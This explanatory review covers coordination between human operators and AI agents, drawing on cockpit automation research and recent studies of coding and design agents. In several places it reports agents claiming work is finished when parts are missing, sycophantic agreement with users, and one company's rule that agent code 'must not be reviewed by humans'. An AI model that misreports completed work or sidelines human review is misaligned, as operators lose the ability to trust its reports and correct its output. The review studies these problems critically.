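# Making agents fit their operators' needs: predictability, understandability and hand-off between people and AI agents

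## What does it mean for an agent to fit its operator's needs?

Human-agent coordination is the study of how people and automated systems work together. Older research in the field comes largely from aircraft cockpits, control rooms and other places where machines took over part of a skilled person's job. Agents built on language models have since brought the same coordination problems to office work and programming.

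An *agent* is an automated system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study based on interviews with 17 software developers, used a similar definition and excluded AI that merely auto-completes code. The *operator* is the person who directs, supervises or works alongside the agent, not the company that deploys it. The *interface* consists of the displays, controls, prompts and messages through which the operator sees and steers the agent. A design team can rebuild the interface without changing how the agent decides and acts.

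Suppose a builder asks an agent to make a worksheet generator keep its line breaks in both the on-screen preview and the exported PDF, then goes to a meeting. An hour later the agent reports that it has finished, but it has fixed only the preview. The builder has to remember the original request, notice that half of it is missing, and decide what to tell the agent next. Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026) invented this case in *Omo* to explain their own tool. They point out that existing software already keeps an agent running and helps people find its window again. The hard part is recovering the goal, the relevant change and a sensible next step.

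*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or nearly so. All 12 had difficulty recovering what an agent had decided and why. One, whose runs typically lasted 5 to 30 minutes, reported spending 30 minutes to an hour making sense of the results, longer than the agent took to do the work. Two others, whose runs could exceed 19 hours, reported spending two hours or more. These are self-reports from a small group of heavy users.

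### Joint activity and its four requirements

In 2004, Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich published a short article on ten challenges for making automation a "team player". Four of them also wrote a longer companion chapter, *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), which extends the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation to relay races, highway traffic and high-school football.

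They start from *joint activity*, an extended set of actions carried out by parties who coordinate with one another. For the activity to be joint, the parties must intend to work together, and what each does must depend significantly on what the other does. Johnson and Vera (2019) explain this interdependence with Clark's example of a sheet of music, which calls for very different processes when one person plays it as a solo and when two people play it as a duet. Two musicians playing the piece in separate rooms are not playing a duet.

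During an hour of delegated work, the builder and the agent depend on each other mainly at the start and at the end. The builder's request shapes what the agent does, and the agent's result determines what the builder can do next. While the builder sits in the meeting, they hardly depend on each other. An agent that always returned complete work, in a form the operator could check at a glance, would need much less of the coordination that Klein and his co-authors describe.

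Joint work begins with the *Basic Compact*, a mostly tacit agreement to cooperate, keep each other informed and repair misunderstandings. Klein and colleagues illustrate it with two drivers leaving a party. Bob doesn't know the way home, so he follows Alice, who does. Alice has to slow down and give up a shorter but more complicated route. Either driver who decides to drop out must tell the other. If a third person set up the convoy, Bob may be unsure whether Alice ever agreed to it. If she then turns down several side streets, he may conclude that she is lost and drive off on his own.

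Three further requirements rest on this agreement:

- *Mutual predictability* is the ability of each party to anticipate what the other will do well enough to plan around it. It covers how long an action will take and how difficult it will be, as well as which action comes next.
- *Mutual directability* is the ability of each party to change what the other is doing as conditions and priorities change.
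- *Common ground* is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and take each other to share. It lets a relay runner say "stick" and trust that a teammate will reach back for the baton. It does not require everyone to know the same things, though it does require continual checking and repair.

The requirements are hard to satisfy separately. Klein and colleagues show why with a flight-simulator study by Nadine Sarter and Woods. A pilot programs a landing approach, including altitude limits at several points. Air traffic control then changes the runway. When the pilot enters the new runway, the automation accepts it but deletes the altitude limits, which still apply. The only sign is that two indications vanish from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened. Another 12 noticed too late to keep within the limits, which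 leaves two who recovered in time.

The automation in that study was directable in the narrow sense, since it took the new runway as soon as the pilots entered it. But the pilots and the automation lacked common ground about which earlier instructions were still in force. The automation dropped the earlier altitudes when the runway changed, whereas a human colleague would have known to keep them. The pilots therefore predicted the wrong descent, and a correct command led to a violation.

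### The ten challenges and the cost of coordination

The 2004 article turns the four requirements into a list of demands on the agent. In condensed form, an agent should:

1. fulfil a Basic Compact, including the work of maintaining common ground;
2. model the intentions and actions of the other participants;
3. be predictable, and be able to predict others;
4. be directable;
5. make its status and intentions obvious;
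6. interpret other participants' signals of status and intention;
7. negotiate goals when the situation changes;
8. plan collaboratively, treating plans as open to revision;
9. help manage attention, so that people notice what matters without drowning in messages;
10. help control the costs of coordination.

Some of these demands concern what the agent shows, while others, such as the second and sixth, concern what it understands about the people it works with, which no display can provide.

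The tenth challenge concerns the effort that the others require. Signalling, monitoring and staying predictable all take time and energy, and the Basic Compact commits every party to keeping that burden down. Agents can easily add to it. Klein and colleagues describe physicians who must trick a computerised monitor into showing critical measures, which adds coordination work to what was once a simple look at the patient's state. Good interface design helps, but in their words "it takes more than skillful design". The agent has to conform to the operator's needs rather than make the operator conform to it. Klein and colleagues also say that the hand-off of information, the basic exchange between people and agents, depends on common ground and mutual predictability.

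The worksheet case shows how these claims fit together. A good interface can put the list of changed files one click away, and Hapuarachchi and Edwards rightly stress that this record reveals the missing export fix. But the builder has to know to look, and the agent has just reported success. If the agent had reported that the preview worked and the export did not, the builder would not have needed to search. To report this accurately, the agent must have kept track of both halves of the request and checked its work against them. Screen design cannot do this for the agent, even though the message on the screen is part of the interface.

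A designer can't reduce the effort of coordination simply by making the agent communicate less. Hand-offs can be short when common ground is good, but every message needs explaining once it decays, and parties who skimp on signals to save effort make a breakdown more likely. Predictability also saves effort, because an operator who can anticipate where an agent will go wrong knows where to check. Adapting to the operator can go too far, since more adaptable agents may be harder to predict, according to the 2004 paper.

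The tenth challenge is best read as a well-motivated hypothesis about where the remaining effort comes from. The reasoning is careful and has cockpit research behind it, but neither the article nor the chapter reports an experiment that improves the interface for one group and the agent's behaviour for another, then compares how much effort remains in each.

### Observability and directability

Two years earlier, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers should build in two characteristics from the beginning. *Observability* means that users can see what an automated agent is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. *Directability* means that they can redirect it fluently when they see a need to step in. Each is weak without the other, because a pilot who sees the machine going wrong must be able to redirect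 it, and has to see what it is doing to know how.

Christoffersen and Woods argue that many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative machines, although investigators have traditionally blamed human error when such systems perform badly. If they are right, anyone who judges an agent by its results may miss a bad fit, because the operator has made up for it. The builder who catches the missing export fix and has it repaired ends up with a working program that shows no sign of the lost half hour.

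Later researchers kept this vocabulary and added to it. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis helped to develop Coactive Design, a method for designing robots that work with people. It calls for observability, predictability and directability. Predictability matters as well as observability because a person who can see an agent's current state cannot always tell what it will do when that state changes.

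### What operators need and what they like

An operator's need here means whatever the operator must have to do the work. Klein and colleagues give the example of web-based driving directions. Services in 2004 offered the fastest route, the shortest route or one that avoided highways. A traveller might need the *least confusing* route, which depends on the streets they already know and the landmarks they would recognise, so more menu options would not have helped. A language model can now take such a request in plain words, but it still has to find out what the traveller knows.

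*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) draws on 102 online discussion threads among developers and identifies three recurring demands of supervising coding agents: keeping the agent's work aligned with the developer's intent, making sure the work is good and not just complete, and continuing to understand work that the developer did not write. The worksheet agent's work did not match its operator's intent, and its report made that work harder to understand.

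Operators' preferences are a poor guide to any of these. Hapuarachchi and Edwards cite a study of document management in which people preferred three-dimensional interfaces but worked no faster with them. Conversational agents can also please their operators in ways a display cannot. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that sycophantic agents, which tend to agree with the user, can reinforce agreement at the expense of useful correction. They would judge success by whether people delegate, verify and intervene appropriately, not by user approval alone.

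The same caution applies to questionnaires. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) draws on common ground, predictability and directability to build a scale of "perceived cooperativity", meaning how capable and cooperative a partner seems. Such a rating is useful, but a builder could rate the worksheet agent highly without ever opening the PDF. Hapuarachchi and Edwards propose a stricter test for a planned study. A person has resumed the work correctly only if they can state the original goal, explain what changed and give an appropriate next instruction.

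Still, designers cannot ignore what people like, because a safeguard that operators won't tolerate doesn't meet their needs. Klein and colleagues note that designers have added warning sounds that play whenever the automation is active, and that practitioners usually remove them as a nuisance. Needs also vary with the stakes. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about reading and approving every line of code that other people would depend on, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. These two developers would need different levels of detail in an agent's reports.

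### A diminished compact

William Clancey argued in 2004 that machines' interactions with people were too shallow to be called "teamwork" or "collaboration", and he preferred to call agents assistants. Klein and colleagues were sympathetic but kept the words because the ideas behind them might help developers build automation that surprised people less often, a reason that doesn't depend on machines being teammates.

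They wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the Basic Compact that people make with each other. At best, some future agents might join in a diminished form, as a young child or a novice does. They expected such agents to interpret language literally, anticipate poorly and miss nuance. They also compared automated help to a five-year-old doing the dishes, since the adult has to supervise instead of washing and may save no effort.

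This judgement was made about the machines of 2004, and part of it is out of date. Today's language models interpret loosely worded requests and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Taking instructions too literally is no longer the main obstacle, but it is still uncertain whether an agent will retain what it and its operator have agreed. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues in the summer of 2025 described agents that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the same project. Models have improved since then, but Mirsky and colleagues still warned in November 2026 that fluent interaction does not by itself establish shared understanding. An agent may give a plausible account of what a person wants, they write, without maintaining a consistent model of it or revising that model when new evidence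 arrives.

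## What does it cost to coordinate with an agent, and who pays?

Coordinating with an agent takes the operator time and effort before the agent starts, while it runs and after it finishes. This *coordination cost* may also fall on other people, including colleagues who never used the agent.

### The parts of the cost

The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervision of machines such as autopilots and industrial robots into five stages. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the result. To find out whether these stages still fit coding agents, Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes each on tasks from their own projects, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervise. They derived seven stages from the sessions and diagrams.

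| Stage | What the developer does | How it revises Sheridan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and success criteria | Takes over the initial teaching, because the agent can act on the plan as written |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes | Much the same |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | New |
| Review | Inspects and tests the finished work | Formerly part of monitoring |
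| Teach | Prompts the agent again to correct a fault | Now covers corrections only |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the fault by hand | Formerly part of intervening |
| Update Assets | Writes lessons into instruction files and other lasting resources | Replaces learning, since the lesson now guides the agent too |

The builder of the worksheet generator goes through most of these. Writing the request is planning, and sitting in the meeting while the agent works is waiting. Opening the PDF and finding the line breaks missing is review. Telling the agent about the export is teaching. The builder then has to review again, whether the agent reruns or the builder fixes the problem by hand. When the agent misses half of a request, the builder has to prompt, wait and check a second time, and a careful builder will also add a line to the project's instructions about testing both outputs.

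Effort at one stage can save effort at another. In the online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, one developer reported that a tight enough plan let the whole job run in a single pass. Others, tired of repeating an instruction, replaced it with an automatic check. But somebody has to write the plan and keep the checks up to date. For small changes, some developers found that typing the explanation took longer than making the edit, so they made the edit themselves.

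Dhanorkar and colleagues found a similar spread in their interviews. They describe four forms of oversight. Two of them, setting limits on the agent and working out a plan with it, happen before it does any of the work, so people who time oversight only from when the agent starts will miss both.

Neither study timed the stages, so they show where the effort goes but very little about how much there is. Park and colleagues tagged 1,114 passages from 30 of the discussion threads, of which 366 concerned review and only 73 monitoring. These counts reflect what developers write about, which may not match how much effort each stage takes. The researchers had also shown the 19 participants Sheridan's five stages before asking them to draw their own, which may have influenced where they separated one stage from the next.

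### What developers say it costs them

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited participants over five weeks in August and September 2026 through LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. They paid six dollars for each valid response.

That offer attracted a lot of bad data. The researchers received 583 submissions and first threw out 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, inattentive or otherwise invalid, including five whose respondents said they were bots or language models. They then dropped 251 that were finished in under 13 minutes, all from the LinkedIn and referral channel, and removed seven more after checking by hand. The final sample held 124 people from LinkedIn and referrals and 79 from Prolific.

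Of these developers, 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload. Of the ten supervision activities in the survey, three stood out as very or extremely demanding. Making sense of code that was not their own, and checking it, came first (59%), closely followed by keeping track of what had changed in different files, sessions or agents (58%) and coping with doubt about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Half the sample said that agents had reduced their workload and also rated at least five of the ten activities as very or extremely demanding.

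These answers are compatible, because an agent can save a developer four hours of typing but add an hour of reading unfamiliar code, which the developer may well find more tiring than any hour of the typing. The missing half of the worksheet job was not unusual, since 41% of respondents often had agents claim to be finished when parts were missing or broken. Many developers also seem to weigh the effort before they delegate, as 38% said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task.

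Developers can also reduce the effort of coordinating with an agent by checking less. Besides writing code, agents run commands, read files and contact outside services, and many of these actions leave no trace in the finished program. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action. Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. So how carefully someone reads code is a poor guide to whether they look closely at what the agent asks to do.

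Those approvals were not all lapses. Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review is sensible, and the survey did not ask whether respondents had already configured their tools to allow certain actions automatically. Half of the respondents also agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, which is harder to defend. They avoided the work of understanding it, at least until somebody needs to change that code.

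All of this evidence is self-reported, which is a serious weakness when the subject is effort. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, when the tools had made them take 19% longer. That trial used the tools of early 2025, and agents have improved enormously since, but people may be no better at judging their own time. The 83% figure is good evidence that developers feel relieved of work, but it doesn't measure how many hours they saved.

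The sample was also not random and included only current users. It therefore missed people who tried agents and gave up because they weren't worth the trouble, which probably makes the reported benefits look more general than they are. Nearly two thirds of respondents lived in the United States. The main results were in the same direction in both recruitment channels, which is reassuring given how much data the screening removed from one of them.

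### How many agents can one person run?

While one agent is running, some developers use the wait to start or supervise another. Robotics researchers worked out a way to estimate how far this can go more than twenty years ago. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined *fan-out* as the number of robots that one user can operate effectively at once. They calculated it from two quantities. One is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while the user ignores it. The other is the effort the user must put into each robot, which they treat as roughly a length of time:

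**fan-out = (unattended time + attention time) / attention time**

Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes unattended and then needs 5 minutes of its operator's attention. Each cycle lasts 25 minutes and occupies the operator for 5 of them, so the operator can run 25 / 5 = 5 agents. If each agent needs 10 minutes of attention, the cycle lasts 30 minutes and the operator can run only 30 / 10 = 3.

Planning, review and correction have to count as part of the attention an agent requires. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic and then works alone for a long time. Writing those instructions could take so much effort that the user ends up worse off than with a simpler robot.

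By the same arithmetic, longer runs don't automatically increase fan-out. An agent that works for 40 minutes and then needs 20 minutes of review gives a fan-out of 3, the same as one that works for 20 and needs 10. Fan-out rises only if review time grows more slowly than working time. The *Atlas* interviewee who needed 30 minutes to an hour to make sense of runs of 5 to 30 minutes had a fan-out somewhere between barely more than 1, for a 5-minute run with an hour of review, and 2, for 30 minutes of each.

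Even these figures are upper bounds. The formula assumes that each agent stops just as the operator becomes free. In practice, two may stop at the same time, and one then sits idle.

It also treats attention time as fixed, although running more agents tends to increase it. Olsen and Wood's 2004 paper *Fan-out* splits the time a user spends on a robot into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing which needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what to do about its problem, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part of that time, so a quicker way of entering commands would save little. Checking and recalling take longer as the number of robots grows. If running several agents adds 2 minutes to the 5 minutes of attention in the first example, fan-out falls from 5 to just under 4.

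Unattended time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by placing a simulated robot at a random spot, giving it a goal and timing it until it reached the goal or stopped making progress. These times were much longer than any they saw in real use. People spotted dead ends and redirected the robot before it got stuck, and they gave it shorter journeys because they did not trust it with small obstacles. The researchers instead measured the time from one command until either the next command or the moment the robot stopped making progress.

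There may also be too little separate work to divide among the agents. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a search with two targets can use at most two robots, and that robots crowded into one corner get in each other's way. Agents editing the same few files have much the same problem.

The simplest robot in these papers stops when it hits a tree, which makes it obvious that its unattended time is over, but a coding agent that has misread a request can carry on working for an hour. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar case, in which a robot rapidly approaches its target while driving into a dead end. The agent's operator learns how long it was usefully unattended only by reviewing its work, so any fan-out calculated beforehand is partly a guess.

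### Who pays when output grows faster than review?

Fan-out describes one person and that person's agents, but in most software companies an author's colleagues also have to understand a change. The author submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the shared code. When agents help authors produce more pull requests, their colleagues have to do the extra reviewing.

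*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company did double the average number of pull requests per active developer, from about 21 a month in early 2025 to about 44 in April 2026. Because the number of active developers also grew, total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice as many pull requests. The amount of reading increased by even more, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

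The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Across the company, the share of pull requests that received a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

So the burden fell first on reviewers, whose workload grew. When they could take on no more, the company automated much of the review and accepted less human scrutiny. It is harder to tell whether that loss of scrutiny will cause problems later. The study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers had to reverse, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The code may have been getting more human review than it needed, with automated review filling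 the gap. The damage may also be slow to appear. Counting reversals within a couple of years does not capture code that nobody understands well enough to maintain, and the study had no data on outages or other incidents. The evidence counts against a sudden collapse in quality but does not rule out slower harm.

The company's target made all this easy to miss, because counting merged pull requests credits the author but leaves out the reviewer's work and the cost of the tools. Average spending on Claude Code, one of these tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. AI's contribution is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools. He and colleagues put it between about 1.5 times and the full doubling. They regard the company as close to a best case, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects.

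Other developers describe the same shift in more personal terms. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that reviewers complain of larger and more numerous pull requests, pressure to produce, and authors who submit careless work, all of which lead to fatigue and skipped reviews. An author who submits an agent's work without reading it saves time by leaving that work to a reviewer. In terms of the Basic Compact, the author has failed to keep coordination costs down for a human partner, even if the author worked smoothly with the agent.

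The paper also describes a sharp disagreement over what to do. One side sees human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its benefits, and the company StrongDM has even instructed its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". The other side holds that people must stay accountable at every step. More practically, the paper suggests planning review capacity alongside output, deciding in advance which changes can go through without a human, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. That seems the minimum for any organisation that sets a target like this one. These steps would show managers how much human review they were giving up, though not how much is enough.

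### What benchmarks count

Tests of agents ought to measure how much work coordination takes, but most score only whether the agent completed the task. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures both, using 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining that an agent can attempt alone or with a person. Its *Human Intervention Rate* is the human's share of all steps in the interaction. It also counts turns, human steps and *tokens*, the small units of text that a language model processes.

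The results give good reason to consider the benefits of human involvement as well as the burden. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, working with a human partner raised the success rate on research tasks from 13% to 67%. When the partner also volunteered information at a fixed point, average success in coding and research rose further. With this change, 27 tasks that had failed now succeeded, but 13 that had succeeded now failed because the extra input came too early or distracted the agent. The models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but there is no obvious reason why badly timed help would no longer be a problem.

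A low intervention rate isn't necessarily good, either. On the research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 involved its human partner in 11% of steps, the lowest rate for any agent in any domain, and passed none of the tasks. It usually delivered a proposal without consulting the person enough.

The intervention rate has a basic flaw as a measure of human effort because it is a proportion. If a person takes five of 20 steps, the rate is 25%. If the agent then takes 80 more steps and the person does the same work, the rate drops to 5%. The rate can also barely change when the burden on the person does. When the researchers varied the simulated person's manner in the bargaining tasks, the average number of clarifying questions from the agent differed by almost four per task, but the intervention rate moved by only four percentage points.

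Counting steps would fix the arithmetic, but it still wouldn't measure how long each step takes. Typing "yes" counts the same as a correction written after half an hour of reading. When the builder opens the PDF, puzzles over the line breaks and sends the agent one sentence, all of that counts as one step.

HAS-Bench also simulated its humans, using GPT-4.1 in the main experiments. This allows hundreds of tasks to run under identical conditions, but it removes nearly everything that makes supervision demanding for a person. A simulated partner doesn't get tired or lose track of the goal during a meeting, and it has no other work waiting. The benchmark also doesn't include a colleague who must later review the result.

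Olsen and Goodrich suggested giving people a second job to do while working with the robot, such as mental arithmetic or reading email, and measuring how much of it they finish. If they finish more of it while the robot performs as well as before, working with the robot requires less of them. The same test would work for a real developer using a coding agent, provided that the researchers also timed whoever reviewed the code.

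## Why is a better interface not enough?

Klein and his co-authors held that interface design can remove only part of the cost of coordination. Their reasons are spread over the ten challenges, but they amount to an argument in four steps:

1. An interface can show what an agent is doing and give the operator a way to step in.
2. It cannot make the agent's choices follow a pattern that the operator can learn.
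3. It cannot make the agent read the operator's signals correctly, such as an edit or a pause.
4. It cannot make the agent spend the operator's attention on what deserves it.

Suppose the worksheet agent tests the exported PDF on some runs but not on others. With a clear log, the builder can see what happened this time. But they have to read the log after every run, because they can't predict from earlier runs whether the agent will test the next PDF.

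The first step concedes a point to designers and is hardly disputed, but the other three can be challenged. A display can make a pattern easier to learn, and a good control can make a signal harder to misread, so a lot depends on how much such improvements can help.

### Surprises in the cockpit

A flight management system can fly an airliner along a programmed route for most of a flight. It works in modes. In one mode it follows the altitudes stored in the route, and in another it holds a rate of climb the pilot has set. Short labels on the main flight display show which modes are active. *Mode confusion* occurs when the pilot believes the system is in one mode but it is in another, so a sensible action has the wrong effect.

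*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) combined a survey, observations of crews in training and a simulator experiment, all on the Boeing 737-300. Of the 887 pilots sent the survey, 135 answered, and 67% of those agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to answer.

In one reported incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots complied but left the old cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft then flew past the point where it should have started descending, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 while the pilots worked out why. When they started the descent, the system took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path.

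In the simulator, the researchers asked 20 pilots how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen described pulling back the throttles but left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which controls engine power and would have pushed the throttles forward again. Of the four who included it, one was following standard procedure and did not know why it mattered.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) defines *automation surprises* as situations in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Weak feedback is an interface problem, but acting without instruction is a matter of the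 system's behaviour. Gaps in mental models can come from either, since people learn a system both from what it shows them and from how consistently it behaves.

A fatal crash at Bangalore had both kinds of cause. According to Sarter and Woods, pilots of that aircraft could enter a mode called "open descent" in three ways. In this mode the engines go to idle and the system ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. One way to enter it was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. The pilot probably did not realise the aircraft was that close, and so had no reason to expect a mode change or check the label. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

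A more prominent label might have helped, but pilots can miss prominent labels too. Boeing's display draws a temporary green box around each new mode, yet the company's research indicates that pilots miss 30% to 40% of these changes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). Pilots cannot watch the labels continuously, so they have to anticipate a change to look at the right moment. The display therefore works best for pilots who can already predict the system. The need to anticipate changes also explains why crews usually discover a surprise from the movement of the aircraft rather than from the displays, as Woods and Sarter found.

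The same research also contains plenty of evidence that the displays were at fault, not only the automation's behaviour. Sarter and Woods repeatedly criticise opaque displays that scatter the relevant data around the cockpit and leave pilots to put it together. When the simulator cut off the radio signal that guides the final descent, the only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even while looking straight at it. In the survey, 54 reports concerned rejected data entries. Most were rejected because the airline was flying three versions of the software that required different formats, and the message "Invalid Entry" did not show which format to use. A competent redesign could have fixed the symbols and the message without changing how the aircraft flew.

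The US Federal Aviation Administration spent two years reviewing modern flight decks and concluded that their systems often surprise pilots and sometimes leave them dangerously confused. The aviation journalist David Learmount reported that the agency could not find a single solution.

### The same autopilot with a better display

Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, tested how much a new display could achieve without changes to the autopilot. The existing display on the MD-11 airliner showed pilots how the automation was controlling speed and altitude, but they had to infer its goal. For instance, the labels "pitch" and "idle" covered more than three different behaviours. In one, the aircraft has flown beyond its ideal descent path and speeds up to get back to it. In another, the path is too steep, so the aircraft holds its speed until the path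 flattens out. On the old display, only the target speed distinguished these two behaviours. The new display labelled them "late descent" and "descent overspeed".

Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle. The researchers stopped the simulator at eight points and asked the pilots, among other things, what the mode display would show next.

| Group | Score for predicting the next display |
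|---|---|
| Existing display, no extra training | 79% |
| Existing display, with training on vertical guidance | 86% |
| New display, with the same training | 91% |

The group with the new display scored significantly better than either of the others, even though its pilots had the least experience of the aircraft, averaging 604 hours against 1,672 in the untrained group. The two groups with the old display did not differ significantly. It is hard to say exactly how much the display contributed, because no group had the new display without the training, and pilots with the new display were predicting different labels from everyone else. But errors fell from 21% to 9% with no change in how the aircraft flew, which is a large gain for new labels and about two hours of training.

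This result limits the second step but doesn't refute it. The new labels worked because the autopilot already had a small set of regular behaviours, eight in normal operation, which the designers could identify from the software. If it had behaved irregularly, the designers would have had no regular behaviours to label. Listing the behaviours of an agent that composes a new plan for every request would be much harder, although a display can still show the plan.

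### The commander who had to call

Showing everyone the same information does not show who has taken it in. Klein and his co-authors watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display of the operation. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had seen the change, so he did an aide's job and called the man to make sure.

The display had given both men the same data, but the commander still had to do the checking that Klein and colleagues say common ground depends on.

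An "acknowledge" button would probably have made this call unnecessary, so the case is weaker evidence for the third step than it first appears. But every member of staff would have to press the button for every event, and people who press a button all day may stop reading the messages above it. Even an honest press shows only that someone saw the message. To save the commander from checking any further, a system would have to detect whether the man's plans had changed to take account of the event, and alert the commander only if they had not. To do that, it would need some representation of what the event meant for the man's job.

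### Two studies of designers at work

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how agents read people's signals. In the first study, 10 professional designers built web pages in Figma, a design program, with an agent they instructed by voice. The designers could watch the agent draw on the shared canvas one operation at a time, while a small character marked its position and short messages described its progress. Each designer had 15 minutes for one section of a page and 25 minutes for a whole page, followed by an interview.

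The display let all 10 designers anticipate the agent's next steps. Before the agent finished, five noticed that it had misunderstood the task, and four realised that their own instructions had been unclear. "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening," one said. Another looked for reference images for the next section while the agent worked.

Watching the agent also made the designers want to join in, by reusing pieces of its unfinished work or fixing something by hand to show it what they meant. But the agent did not separate the designer's edits from its own when it tracked changes to the canvas, so it sometimes misread or reversed an edit. Designers who experienced this avoided intervening while the agent was working, and described their ideas in the interview instead. Six designers also attributed their reluctance to bad experiences with earlier agents.

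The researchers then built a second agent, called CLEO. It kept separate records of its own actions and the designer's. It also tried to work out what each edit meant, and revised its plan only when the designer's actions conflicted with the plan or suggested a new direction. Twelve designers used CLEO for a 30-minute task with fixed requirements and a 40-minute task with a free choice of design. In a second session, they watched recordings of their work and explained what they had been doing.

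The study covers 255 turns, where a turn is everything the agent did in response to one request. A turn could include several kinds of activity, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the designer did while CLEO worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched without intervening | 70.20% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.41% |
| Worked concurrently with it | 33.73% |
| Gave it further instructions or a new task | 26.67% |
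| Stopped it | 7.06% |

While the agent worked, designers edited the element it was working on, finished a part it had not reached, or copied its unfinished work to develop separately. They also made changes by hand to show the agent what they wanted, which several found easier than describing fine adjustments, such as spacing, in words.

Designers sometimes stepped in because the agent had done poor work (15.29% of turns) or misunderstood the task (10.59%). They also stepped in because they wanted to see or use results sooner (14.51%), because the work was ready for detailed refinement (9.80%), or because the agent's unfinished work had given them an idea (4.31%). A more capable agent should need fewer corrections, but designers would still have these other reasons to take part.

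Neither study included a controlled comparison, and comparing the two studies with each other doesn't provide one. The designers who used CLEO had at least two years' experience, while the first study required one, and they practised for 30 minutes beforehand. CLEO also had two interface improvements, a stop button and the ability to accept spoken instructions while it worked. Any of these differences could have encouraged people to join in. The 33.73% figure measures how often designers worked alongside CLEO, not how often CLEO understood them.

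The first study is the better evidence for the third step. Its display worked as intended and people could see where their help was needed, yet some stopped helping because of what the agent did with their edits. The behavior of CLEO's users also gives some support to the second step. When they had no idea how well CLEO could handle a task, many watched it from start to finish and held back even when they saw a reason to step in.

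Interface designers can still make signals easier to read. Four of CLEO's users wanted to move its on-screen character, either placing it near an element to direct its attention there or sending it away to work alone. This would reduce the agent's guesswork but not eliminate it. A designer who changes the colour of one button may want only that button changed or all of them, and the agent could not tell which from the character's position.

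### Prompts, plans and attention

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the company's own data on users of its coding agent. They approve 97% of permission prompts, which ask about individual actions, but reject 39% of plans.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That is plausible, since the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often approved actions without close review. But most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful reader would approve too. An operator may also reject a safe plan just to change one detail. So the gap between the two figures exaggerates the difference in attention by an unknown amount.

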